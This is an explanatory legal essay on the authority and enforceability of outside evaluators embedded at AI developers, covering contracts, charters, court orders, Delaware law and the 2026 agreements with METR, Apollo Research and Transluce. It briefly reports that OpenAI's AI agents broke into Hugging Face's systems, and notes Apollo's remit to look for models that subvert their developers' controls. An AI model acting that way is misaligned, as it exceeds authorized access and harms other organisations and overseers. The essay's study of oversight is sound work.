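# Outside monitors of AI developers: where their legal authority comes from and what they can enforce

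## What a monitor is and where its powers can come from

A monitor is an outside person or body that checks what a company does and may report on it, advise it or block it. In the United States, monitors spread mainly through settlements between prosecutors and companies. *Compliance monitoring and state attorney general investigations* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2018) dates the first monitor in a federal criminal settlement to 1995, in connection with the sentencing of the utility Consolidated Edison for disclosure failures after a steam-pipe explosion. In late 2026 the developers of the most capable AI models began to admit monitors too, though no prosecutor required them to. These monitors, called embedded evaluators, are outside assessors who work inside an AI developer with access to some internal systems, records or staff.

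Suppose an outside evaluator, after some weeks inside an AI company, concludes that the company should not release its new model. The company's leaders look at the same results, disagree, and keep the release date of Monday. What the evaluator can do before then depends on which powers it holds and what can enforce each one if the company refuses to comply.

### Four powers

The power to see covers documents, systems and staff, and a monitor's other powers depend on it. Access that looks broad can still be inadequate. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, because the work depends on access to people. Companies also limit that access. Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's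 outside assessors, must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, Boise State Public Radio reported in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The power to publish lets the evaluator tell outsiders what it found. Unlike the other three powers, it doesn't require anyone at the company to act, so the legal question is whether the company can stop the publication, cut parts of it, or sue afterwards. An agreement can also restrict when the evaluator publishes. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the research nonprofit Transluce says it has agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which would seem to include a model awaiting release on Monday.

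The power to recommend is the weakest power a monitor can have. The company may or may not have to reply to the monitor's advice. Recommendations carry more weight when someone with leverage over the company is watching how it responds. A company under threat of prosecution, for example, will usually take its monitor's recommendations seriously, whatever the document that appointed the monitor calls them.

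An evaluator with the power to block, or veto, can stop or delay the company's decision, replacing the company's judgment with its own. Transluce's published terms provide for access, redactions and a way to escalate disagreements, but do not list a veto.

### Five sources of authority

In *What Does it Mean to be a Monitor?*, law professor Veronica Root sorts monitors by what creates them, which can be a court order, a settlement with an enforcement agency, or the company's own consent. A company may consent under pressure from prosecutors or because it wants to win back public trust. Root concludes that a single set of rules for all monitors would be misguided because, for example, the need for a judge's involvement differs completely from one kind to the next. A monitor of an AI developer could also get its authority from the company's charter or a statute. For monitors created by consent,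 the source of authority is a contract, unless the consent is part of a deal with prosecutors.

Most outside access to AI developers today rests on contracts, which bind the parties that sign them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes these as bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. If the company breaks one, the evaluator can sue. The usual remedy is damages, meaning money for the loss, which is a poor fit because a premature release causes the evaluator almost no financial loss. The evaluator would want an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. A judge has discretion over whether to grant one, and will first want to see a clause in which the company gave up the release decision.

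A company's **charter**, or certificate of incorporation, is the document filed with the state that creates the company and can allocate powers within it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the board of directors runs the business except where the corporation statute or the charter provides otherwise. A charter can therefore take a decision out of the board's sole control, which an ordinary contract may fail to do.

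Directors also owe the company and its stockholders a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty of care and loyalty. They must inform themselves before they decide, and they must decide in the company's interest. Stockholders can sue over a breach of that duty, but an outside evaluator normally cannot. The evaluator's written warning could still be used in such a suit as evidence of what the directors knew before the release.

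**Court order.** A judge can order a company to admit a monitor, but only in a lawsuit that somebody has a legal right to bring. An evaluator can't sue merely because it thinks the company is wrong. Disobeying the order is contempt, and the court can punish the person who disobeys or use fines or detention to make them comply. This power does not depend on the parties' agreement. *Pretrial injunctive relief*, from LexisNexis, notes that American case law treats it as inherent in all courts.

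Federal judges often work through a special master, a person appointed under Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure to carry out defined tasks. The appointing order sets out the master's duties, their limits, the pay and how the court will review the findings, according to the Australian Law Reform Commission's summary, *Masters—United States*. Under Rule 53, a master can penalize a party for certain failures, such as withholding evidence, unless the appointing order directs otherwise. For contempt, the master can only recommend a penalty to the judge.

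**Settlement with a public authority.** Companies agree to these monitors, usually because the alternative is worse. The strongest form is the consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its own order. Plaintiffs prefer it, according to Lehman and Phelps in *Consent Decree*, because the court keeps jurisdiction over the case and can hold a company that disobeys in contempt. With an ordinary settlement, the injured side generally has to file a new lawsuit for breach.

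A monitor's powers depend heavily on the wording of the decree. In a union case described in Mondaq's *Navigating the challenges that arise for union monitors*, the judge held that an election officer's power to "supervise" should be read as broadly as possible, and election monitors have since used a wide range of powers.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file charges but suspend them while the company meets conditions, sometimes including a monitor. HSBC signed one in 2012. If the company breaks the conditions, prosecutors can resume the case, and that threat pressures the company to comply, much as the threat of contempt does under a decree.

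State authorities can obtain similar commitments. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose), they secured 20 concessions, according to the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. This duty is substantial, but it does not give an outsider a veto.

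A statute can bind a company without its consent. A legislature can require developers to admit a monitor, set the penalty for refusing, and name the agency that imposes it. In the United States, the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation limits the handing of government power to private bodies, so a law that let a nonprofit halt releases solely on its own judgment would invite a challenge.

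### Who can compel obedience

The table shows the four powers for each of the five sources. Each cell names who could make an unwilling company comply, assuming the relevant document grants the monitor that power.

| Source | See | Publish | Recommend | Block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A court, if the monitor sues for breach | Nobody needs to; the company can sue if the monitor breaks confidentiality | Nobody, though a court could enforce a promise to reply | A court, if a judge is willing to order the company to honor the veto |
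| Charter | A court, at the suit of someone with standing to enforce the charter | A court, if the charter requires disclosure | Nobody; directors remain free to reject the advice after considering it | A court, which can set aside a decision that lacked the required consent |
| Court order | The judge, through contempt | The judge, who controls what becomes public | The judge, after turning the advice into an order | The judge, through an injunction and contempt |
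| Settlement with a public authority | The authority, by suing or reviving charges; under a consent decree, the judge | The authority or the judge, depending on the terms | The authority, if the terms make refusal a breach | The authority or the judge |
| Statute | The agency or a court, with the penalties in the statute | The agency or a court | Nobody, unless the statute requires a reply or compliance | The agency or a court |

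Apart from publishing, nearly everything a monitor can make a company do depends on whether a judge, prosecutor or agency is willing to act, and how quickly. For example, if an evaluator has a contractual right to veto a release that is three days away, it may have to prove its claim over a weekend.

As a working rule, a company can agree to almost any inspection without a statute, but forcing inspection on an unwilling company, or attaching legal consequences to a refusal, takes a court, a charter provision or legislation. Settlements involve both consent and compulsion, because the company agrees to the terms and a court or prosecutor then holds it to them. A hostile report can hurt a company badly in the press or with customers, and many evaluators have no other leverage, but the company can still legally release the model.

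### Auditors, regulators and board committees

An auditor checks claims or practices against a standard and gives an opinion that others can rely on. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing similarly, as third parties verifying developers' claims about safety and security and evaluating their systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. A monitor more often stays for a period to check whether the company is doing what it agreed to do. After the $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement of 2012, for example, the monitor Joseph Smith spent his term checking five large banks against more than 300 standards for servicing home loans. He filed public reports with the court, and the banks paid his expenses.

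The two jobs overlap in practice. Brundage and colleagues want audits to continue as AI systems change, which would make an auditor much like a monitor. Titles don't distinguish the two either. A U.S. Department of Justice memorandum on settlements with state and local governments treats any third party whose job is to check compliance as a monitor, even one called a "trustee" or "auditor".

Unlike a regulator, a monitor in a settlement has no public power of its own, and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2018) warns against treating it as an extension of law enforcement or a way to continue the investigation. The monitor is also supposed to be independent of both the government and the company. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic compared its scheme with METR, the nonprofit evaluator it admitted in October 2026, to bank supervision,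 in which regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is fair about how close the outsiders get, but not about what happens when they are refused access. A bank that shuts out its examiners defies an agency with statutory powers over it, while a developer that shuts out its evaluator has, at most, broken an agreement.

A board committee is part of the company. Its members are directors who owe the fiduciary duty described above, and they can stop a release if the board has given them that authority. A monitor with no veto can therefore benefit from a committee's support. Transluce, for example, can take disputes over access or redactions to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings. An evaluator may persuade such a committee to hold back a model, but the decision belongs to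 the directors.

### Legality, enforceability and legitimacy

People who argue about monitors often confuse legality, enforceability and legitimacy. An arrangement is legal if the law permits it, and enforceable if somebody can make the company comply with it. A monitor is legitimate if the people its decisions affect have good reason to accept its authority, which depends on who chose the monitor, who pays it and who can correct its mistakes.

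A contract that lets an evaluator inspect everything is plainly lawful, and a court could enforce it, but it may not let the evaluator stop anything, including a release. Public authorities can have the opposite problem, with ample means of coercion but too little legal power to use them to impose a monitor. In *Cobell v. Norton* (2003), a federal appeals court removed a monitor whom a trial judge had reappointed over the government's objection. In *Microsoft v Commission* (2007), a European Union court annulled part of an order that imposed a monitoring trustee, the EU's name for an outside person who checks compliance with a competition decision.

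Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to write into a document. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and experts have questioned the reviewers' independence for that reason, NDTV reported in *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, raised a different concern, telling Krywko that seating auditors alongside the company's own staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." Neither better contract drafting nor full enforcement by a court would resolve her concern.

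## Appointing a monitor by contract

A contract is the quickest way to put a monitor inside a company, because only the company and the monitor have to agree. They can decide how long the monitor stays, which systems and staff it can access, what it may publish and what happens when they disagree. They could also agree on a veto. Anthropic, OpenAI and their evaluators have described enough of their 2026 agreements to show how much developers have been willing to concede.

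### From pledges to signed agreements

OpenAI gave METR temporary access once before any of these agreements existed. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then allowed two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit to examine what the agents had done. The three had two days on site and came back twice at OpenAI's invitation, for six days in all, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR did the work unpaid. It is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from developers, though developers do give it access and free use of their models, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is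 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. The first step of his plan was embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and spoke of giving independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

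Neither pledge was a contract. In American law a promise generally binds only if the other side gives something in exchange for it, and no evaluator had given either company anything. An evaluator that reasonably spent money because of such a promise can sometimes recover it under a doctrine called promissory estoppel. The pledges named no evaluator and set no terms, though, so that claim would be weak. (Public authorities have other ways to hold a company to its public statements.)

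Six days later, Anthropic named its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company said it expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic also acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic will pay Accenture, an obvious conflict of interest, and that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

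On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord also covers internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (September 2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. It is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so evaluators cannot go to court to enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit (September 2026) reported in *'Robust Internal Control'*. When OpenAI announced its own assessors, it said the program supported its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

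The hard bargaining took place in October, mainly over what outside reviewers could publish. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. On October 14, METR publicly proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose redactions and any limits on access. Anthropic announced METR's new access the next day, and a person familiar with the talks said the company had recently become more open. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

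### What the agreements provide

Anthropic sorts its evaluators into three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator in the top tier, has similar publication rights and the most access. Accenture has narrower rights than METR, and its work, which its AI business Faculty will lead, is at an early stage.

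METR's six people at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or legally privileged material. By default they also can't see model architecture, because they may work for other developers too, but Anthropic says it generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the source for these details, adds that the team accepted binding agreements in return and has to keep its work from METR colleagues, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

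OpenAI gave each of its assessors a separate subject. Apollo Research will look for models that try to subvert their own alignment or their developers' controls. METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but it is closer to a consultant than to a monitor because it reports mainly to the people it is checking.

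The table compares the four arrangements with the most detailed terms. "Not stated" means the company and the evaluator appear to have announced no specific term. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also lists general protocols for its assessors, including some on disputes, attestation and publication, and the table notes where these probably fill a gap. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the statements that Mowshowitz quotes, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

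| Clause | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and team | Six people; length not stated | Six people for four months | Not stated | Six weeks from early December 2026; team size not stated |
| Systems | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Relevant code, data, training results and model checkpoints | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
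| Staff | Employees may share information as they would with a colleague | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not stated | No interview right among the listed terms |
| Who sets the scope | Not stated; METR may report on risks, incidents and company practices | Both agree on claims, models and periods; OpenAI may withhold material on listed grounds | METR sets priorities within the agreed run and access | Both agree on the subject; OpenAI decides on requests for more access |
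| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Not stated | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Attestation of what employees say | Not stated | OpenAI must attest, or Apollo must establish the point independently | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol |
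| Disputes | Not stated | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI's general protocol | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee |
| Payment | None | Not stated | None | None; OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Publication | METR's own assessments; Anthropic has no veto over them | Two reports, with methods and limitations | Not stated | One report, excluding results on internal-only models |
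| Termination | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Power to block a release | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |
| Main sources | Infobae, Clubic | Apollo Research, UA.News | Mowshowitz | Transluce |

Some of OpenAI's commitments are also tentative. OpenAI wrote that it "intends" to conduct two assessments with METR and that the two organizations had "preliminarily agreed" on the one that tests OpenAI's monitoring systems. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still open. Courts don't usually enforce an agreement to agree later. Some states, including Delaware, will enforce an express promise to negotiate in good faith, but a company can negotiate in good faith and still refuse to sign a final agreement.

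### How much of a finding reaches the public

METR's November 5 report on Anthropic is the best available test of how a publication right works in practice. The review began before the embedding arrangement and is separate from it, but it raised the same problem with redactions. METR studied about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and concluded that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration. METR published the report even though the timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public that month.

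Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detailed estimates. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The risk of speeding up other developers is a real safety concern, and no contract clause can remove it. Outsiders who want to know what is driving Anthropic's speedup still have to trust METR for part of the explanation.

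Apollo's agreement covers what happens when an employee tells an evaluator something in conversation. If an engineer says that a safety test was skipped, Apollo can't publish that on the engineer's word alone. It can look for independent evidence, such as test logs, or ask OpenAI to formally attest that the statement is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

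A developer has a fair reason to want this clause, since an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But the clause also lets OpenAI decide whether Apollo can publish claims that only OpenAI's staff can support. OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can interview, so an employee with bad news has a limited chance of getting it to the public. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, because a refusal can look suspicious, but readers would still not learn what the employee said.

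Transluce's terms rely on the same kind of disclosure. It may ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It also plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Apollo calls such reporting rights "meta-transparency". They put little burden on a developer and are worth asking for in any agreement, because without them, when a monitor reports no problems, readers cannot tell whether restricted access kept it from finding any.

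### No evaluator can block a release

No published term gives any of these evaluators the power to stop or delay a release. In its agreement with METR, Anthropic gave up a veto over what METR publishes, but METR did not gain a veto over Anthropic's models. Press coverage can suggest otherwise because it uses the word "veto" prominently. Anthropic wrote in its September announcement about Accenture that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is consistent with the company keeping the decision about whether to release them.

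The announcements also don't mention a waiting period between an evaluator's report and a release, a duty to reply to recommendations, or a payment owed if the developer breaks the agreement. Even a short waiting period would give an evaluator time to warn a board committee or go public before the model is released. Without one, an evaluator who objects a few days before a release may have no contractual right to delay it.

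The omission most likely to cause trouble is a lack of termination terms. If a contract has no end date, American courts often let either side end it on reasonable notice. A developer that disliked an evaluator's early findings might therefore end such a contract lawfully. If the contract was for a fixed term, such as a six-week pilot, the developer might let it expire. A well-drafted agreement would specify who can terminate it, for what reasons and with how much notice. It would also let the evaluator publish its existing findings and disclose that the developer ended the work.

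### The dispute over employee-like access

OpenAI's November terms drew criticism within a day, mostly because Altman had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Von Arx values employee interviews because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed, and a list of pre-approved interviewees makes that less likely.

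Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and gives each of them different terms. It also pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's review would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had written in that proposal that evaluators should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

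OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not on the approved list, and there is a process for getting company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads frontier assurances at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

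The critics have the stronger argument on the pledge itself. Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and OpenAI's reply doesn't really dispute this. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, though he welcomes the program because it is voluntary and the assessors are credible. He thinks OpenAI may well be meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which asked for less. OpenAI's point about standards also has some merit, since Anthropic had said much the same in September.

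However, more access would not give monitors enforcement power. Most employees can't stop a release either. METR's position at Anthropic is closer to an employee's than the position of any assessor at OpenAI is, but METR has no stated veto.

### Who can sue on the agreement

As a party to the contract, an evaluator can sue a developer that breaks it. Most American states share the rules below, and some of the examples come from California, where both developers are headquartered. An agreement may choose another state's law or send disputes to private arbitration, so a prospective monitor should check both clauses before signing.

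Most outsiders to a contract cannot sue over a breach, even if it affects them. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, separates intended beneficiaries from incidental ones. Someone is an intended beneficiary if the parties meant to benefit them and if giving them a right to performance fits what the parties intended. Anyone else who would gain from the contract is an incidental beneficiary and has no claim under it.

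California's test is demanding. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), an employee tried to sue her employer's payroll company, arguing that its errors had left her underpaid. The state's supreme court asked whether she would in fact benefit from the contract, whether a motivating purpose of the parties was to benefit her, and whether letting her sue fit the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. The court ruled against her because, although employees gain from accurate payroll, it found that the employer had hired the company for its own benefit, to help with its own obligations.

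A user of an AI model, or a member of the public worried about it, would have an even harder time enforcing the contract. Either could say that the evaluation exists for their safety, but the developer would answer, and a court would probably agree, that it never expected to face lawsuits from the whole public over an evaluator's badge or laptop.

The parties can change this by naming an outsider in the agreement, for instance by stating that a second nonprofit may enforce the waiting period if the evaluator does not. This would help because an evaluator that sues a developer risks losing access to it, and perhaps to other developers, while an outsider with no such relationship has less to lose. Developers have reason to refuse, since the term would let another party sue them, and many commercial contracts include a clause that rules out third-party rights altogether.

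### Why damages come out small

Courts usually measure damages by the injured party's expectation, meaning the position it would have been in if the other side had kept its promise.

Suppose a developer promises to wait 14 days after receiving an evaluator's report before releasing its model, but releases it on day two. The evaluator would not have earned any more money if the developer had waited. It may have wasted staff time, say $200,000 worth, and it can claim for that if it can prove the amount with reasonable certainty. But an unpaid evaluator that would have spent the money anyway may get only nominal damages, a token sum such as one dollar for the breach.

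The calculation leaves out the harm the agreement was meant to prevent. If the model helps someone carry out a cyberattack during those 12 days, the victims bear that loss, not the evaluator. The victims may have their own claims, but those would not arise from the evaluator's contract. Punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the claimant, are also generally unavailable for a breach of contract, even a deliberate one.

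Payment improves the evaluator's position only slightly. If a developer wrongly dismisses a paid evaluator, the evaluator can usually claim the rest of its fee, less whatever it saves by not finishing the work. A large developer could easily pay that and release the model on schedule.

### When a court orders performance

The evaluator would therefore ask for an injunction or for specific performance, which is an order to carry out a contractual promise. Under the *Restatement*, courts don't order performance if damages would adequately protect the claimant. To judge adequacy, they consider how hard the loss is to prove and whether money could buy a suitable substitute.

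Both points favor the evaluator. It can't easily put a price on a missed evaluation, and it can't buy access to an unreleased model anywhere else. A small loss can even help its case. In the English case *Beswick v Beswick* (1967), a man had transferred his coal business to his nephew, who promised to pay the man's widow £5 a week. The nephew stopped after one payment. The widow could sue only on behalf of her husband's estate, and the nephew argued that the estate was entitled only to nominal damages because it had lost nothing. The House of Lords ordered him to pay the annuity, since a token award would have let him keep the business without keeping his promise. American courts need not follow an English decision, but the *Restatement* takes a similar view of promises made for someone else's benefit.

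Other factors weigh against an order. A court can refuse one that would cause the developer unreasonable hardship, and a delayed release could cost the developer a great deal. Courts also avoid orders that they would have to supervise for months, and they are reluctant to force people to work together. So an order requiring staff to keep cooperating candidly with six evaluators is difficult to obtain and even harder to police. An order not to release a named model before a named date is much simpler, because anyone can see whether the developer has obeyed. A promised veto might therefore be easier to enforce than promised access, provided that the contract states it in those plain terms and the company had the authority to agree to it.

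The larger problem is that lawsuits are slow, even when a court expedites them. In July 2022 Twitter sued Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company. The merger agreement expressly provided for specific performance, and Delaware's Court of Chancery agreed to move quickly, but it still scheduled the trial for October. An evaluator facing a release within days would need a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction, which keep things as they are until the court can decide. To get either, the evaluator would generally have to show that it was likely to win, that it would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, that the balance of hardship favored it, and that the order would serve the public interest.

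The court can also require the evaluator to post security, from which the developer can claim compensation if the order turns out to be wrong. A donation-funded nonprofit trying to delay a major product could be unable to raise the sum. A well-drafted contract can lower some of these barriers. It can state that an early release would cause irreparable harm, and judges, particularly in Delaware, have often given weight to such clauses. The parties can also agree that the evaluator will post little or no security, though a judge may not accept that.

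Under the same contract, a developer may have a strong claim against an evaluator that publishes too much but face only a weak one if it shuts the evaluator out. Leaked trade secrets are a classic example of irreparable harm, and the developer can also prove large financial losses.

### The limit on deterrent sums

The parties could try to solve the damages problem by agreeing on a sum in advance. A developer might promise to pay $500 million if it releases a model during the waiting period, which is enough to make even a very large company hesitate.

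American courts will enforce an agreed sum, which they call liquidated damages, only if it is a reasonable estimate of loss. Under the *Restatement*, reasonableness depends on the anticipated or actual loss and on how hard the loss is to prove. An unreasonably large sum is an unenforceable penalty. If the evaluator's likely loss is $200,000, a payment of $500 million is 2,500 times that loss and would be a penalty. The evaluator would then have to prove its actual loss, which is the problem the agreed sum was meant to solve.

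California is somewhat more generous to business contracts. Its Civil Code treats the clause as valid unless the party resisting it proves it was unreasonable when the contract was made. But in *Ridgley v. Topa Thrift & Loan* (1998), the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a charge of six months' interest that a lender would have waived for a borrower who always paid on time. The charge punished late payment and bore no reasonable relationship to the harm a late payment would cause.

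An evaluator could defend a smaller figure by listing the costs it might face if a model were released over its objection, such as testing the model again, publishing an urgent warning and repairing its reputation. Those costs could plausibly reach a few million dollars for a large evaluation, and a court should allow some latitude because they are hard to estimate. It is uncertain whether the court would also count harm to the public if the contract named the public as a beneficiary, so an evaluator shouldn't rely on that.

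Relabeling the payment doesn't help much. Courts apply the same approach to a bond that the developer forfeits on breach, and sending the money to a charity does not make the amount a more reasonable estimate of the evaluator's loss. The parties could instead give the developer a genuine choice between waiting 14 days and paying a fee to release early. Courts are more willing to enforce that, but it undermines the veto, because a developer that pays the fee has kept its contract and the evaluator has no basis for an injunction.

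Clauses meant to deter breach are easier to enforce under European law. In France, parties may agree on a penalty, though a judge may reduce one that is manifestly excessive. German judges have a similar power but generally cannot use it when a merchant promised the penalty in the course of business. An evaluator dealing with a developer's European subsidiary could ask for French or German law to govern the agreement. If the evaluator later had to collect the money in the United States, the developer would probably argue that the penalty violates American public policy.

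## Giving an outsider a veto through the company's charter

A company may not have the power to give an outside evaluator a veto by contract. Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware corporations, and a contract that lets an outsider overrule their directors may be invalid even if both sides signed it willingly. The same veto is much more likely to be valid if it is written into the company's charter.

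### Why a contractual veto is vulnerable

The obstacle to giving an outsider a veto by contract is section 141(a) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law*. It puts the board in charge of the company's business unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise, and it makes no exception for contracts.

Some contracts that limit a board must still be valid. Companies routinely promise lenders that they won't borrow more, or suppliers that they won't buy from anyone else. The Delaware Court of Chancery, the trial court that hears most of the state's corporate disputes, tried to distinguish valid limits from invalid ones in *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis & Company* (2024).

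When the banker Ken Moelis took his investment bank public in 2014, he held 96.8% of the votes, according to InvestmentNews' *Delaware court kills pension fund's nine-year challenge to Moelis & Company control* (2026). He also signed an agreement with the company that required the board to get his written approval for 18 kinds of decision, including issuing stock, paying dividends and appointing senior officers. A pension fund that bought shares in November 2014 sued in March 2023.

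Vice Chancellor Travis Laster first asked whether the agreement was a commercial deal or an arrangement for governing the company. A lender's restrictions protect its loan, but Moelis's approval rights protected no such exchange and existed to control what the board did. Laster then applied a 1956 test for whether an agreement takes away, to a very substantial degree, the directors' freedom to use their own best judgment. Moelis's rights covered nearly everything a board does, so Laster held them invalid on their face, meaning the company could never lawfully apply them.

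A veto over model releases would be harder to classify. It looks commercial because the evaluator provides a service and the veto covers only one type of decision. But deciding when to release a model is among the most important things an AI developer's board does, and the evaluator has no loan or other investment for the veto to protect. A 14-day waiting period, which leaves the final decision with the board, would probably survive a legal challenge, but an open-ended veto over every release would be at serious risk.

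Laster also observed that Moelis could have lawfully obtained most of the same rights through the charter. The form matters because a board can sign a contract by itself, while a charter amendment generally needs a stockholder vote. Anyone can also read a charter before buying shares.

### The new statute and the appeal

*Moelis* alarmed companies and investors with similar agreements, and within months the Delaware General Assembly passed *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (2024), which the governor signed that July. It added section 122(18), which lets a corporation make governance contracts with its current or prospective stockholders despite section 141(a). Such a contract can require someone's consent before the company takes a specified action. The law firm Richards, Layton & Finger (2024) says the amendment was largely meant to "remove the taint of facial invalidity" from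 these agreements. Dozens of law professors opposed the bill, partly because it let a board give away power without asking stockholders.

Under the section, a contract can't conflict with the company's charter or contain a term that would be unlawful in a charter. Jenner & Block's *Validity of Stockholder Agreements with Delaware Corporations* points out that the section settles only whether such agreements are valid on their face. A stockholder can still argue that directors breached their fiduciary duty by signing one or by the way they acted under it.

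The new section did not apply to lawsuits already under way, so the *Moelis* appeal went ahead under the old law. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed Laster's judgment because the pension fund had sued too late. The delay mattered only if the approval rights were voidable (open to challenge but capable of being ratified) rather than void from the start. According to O'Connell and Lagoumis (2026), in *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund*, the court asked whether the company had any lawful way to grant these rights, even if the agreement was the wrong one. It did, because it could have put them in its charter. The rights were therefore only voidable, and the delay of nearly nine years barred the claim.

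The court did not decide whether the approval rights were valid and avoided ruling on section 122(18), as Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery's Ruling in Moelis* (2026) notes. Laster's reasoning therefore remains the most detailed guide to contracts that the new section does not cover, though the higher court might not follow it.

The ruling helps monitors a little. Because a charter could contain a release veto, a contractual veto would probably be voidable too, and a stockholder who knew about it for years might lose the right to object, though a new veto would not have that protection. The developer might also raise section 141(a) as a defense when the evaluator sues to stop a release, but a judge may be unsympathetic to a company that tries to escape a promise it advertised.

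### Section 122(18) and a monitor without shares

Section 122(18), in the bill that the Delaware General Assembly passed, protects only contracts with stockholders "in its or their capacity as such". An evaluator that owns no stock and has no plans to acquire any falls outside that wording.

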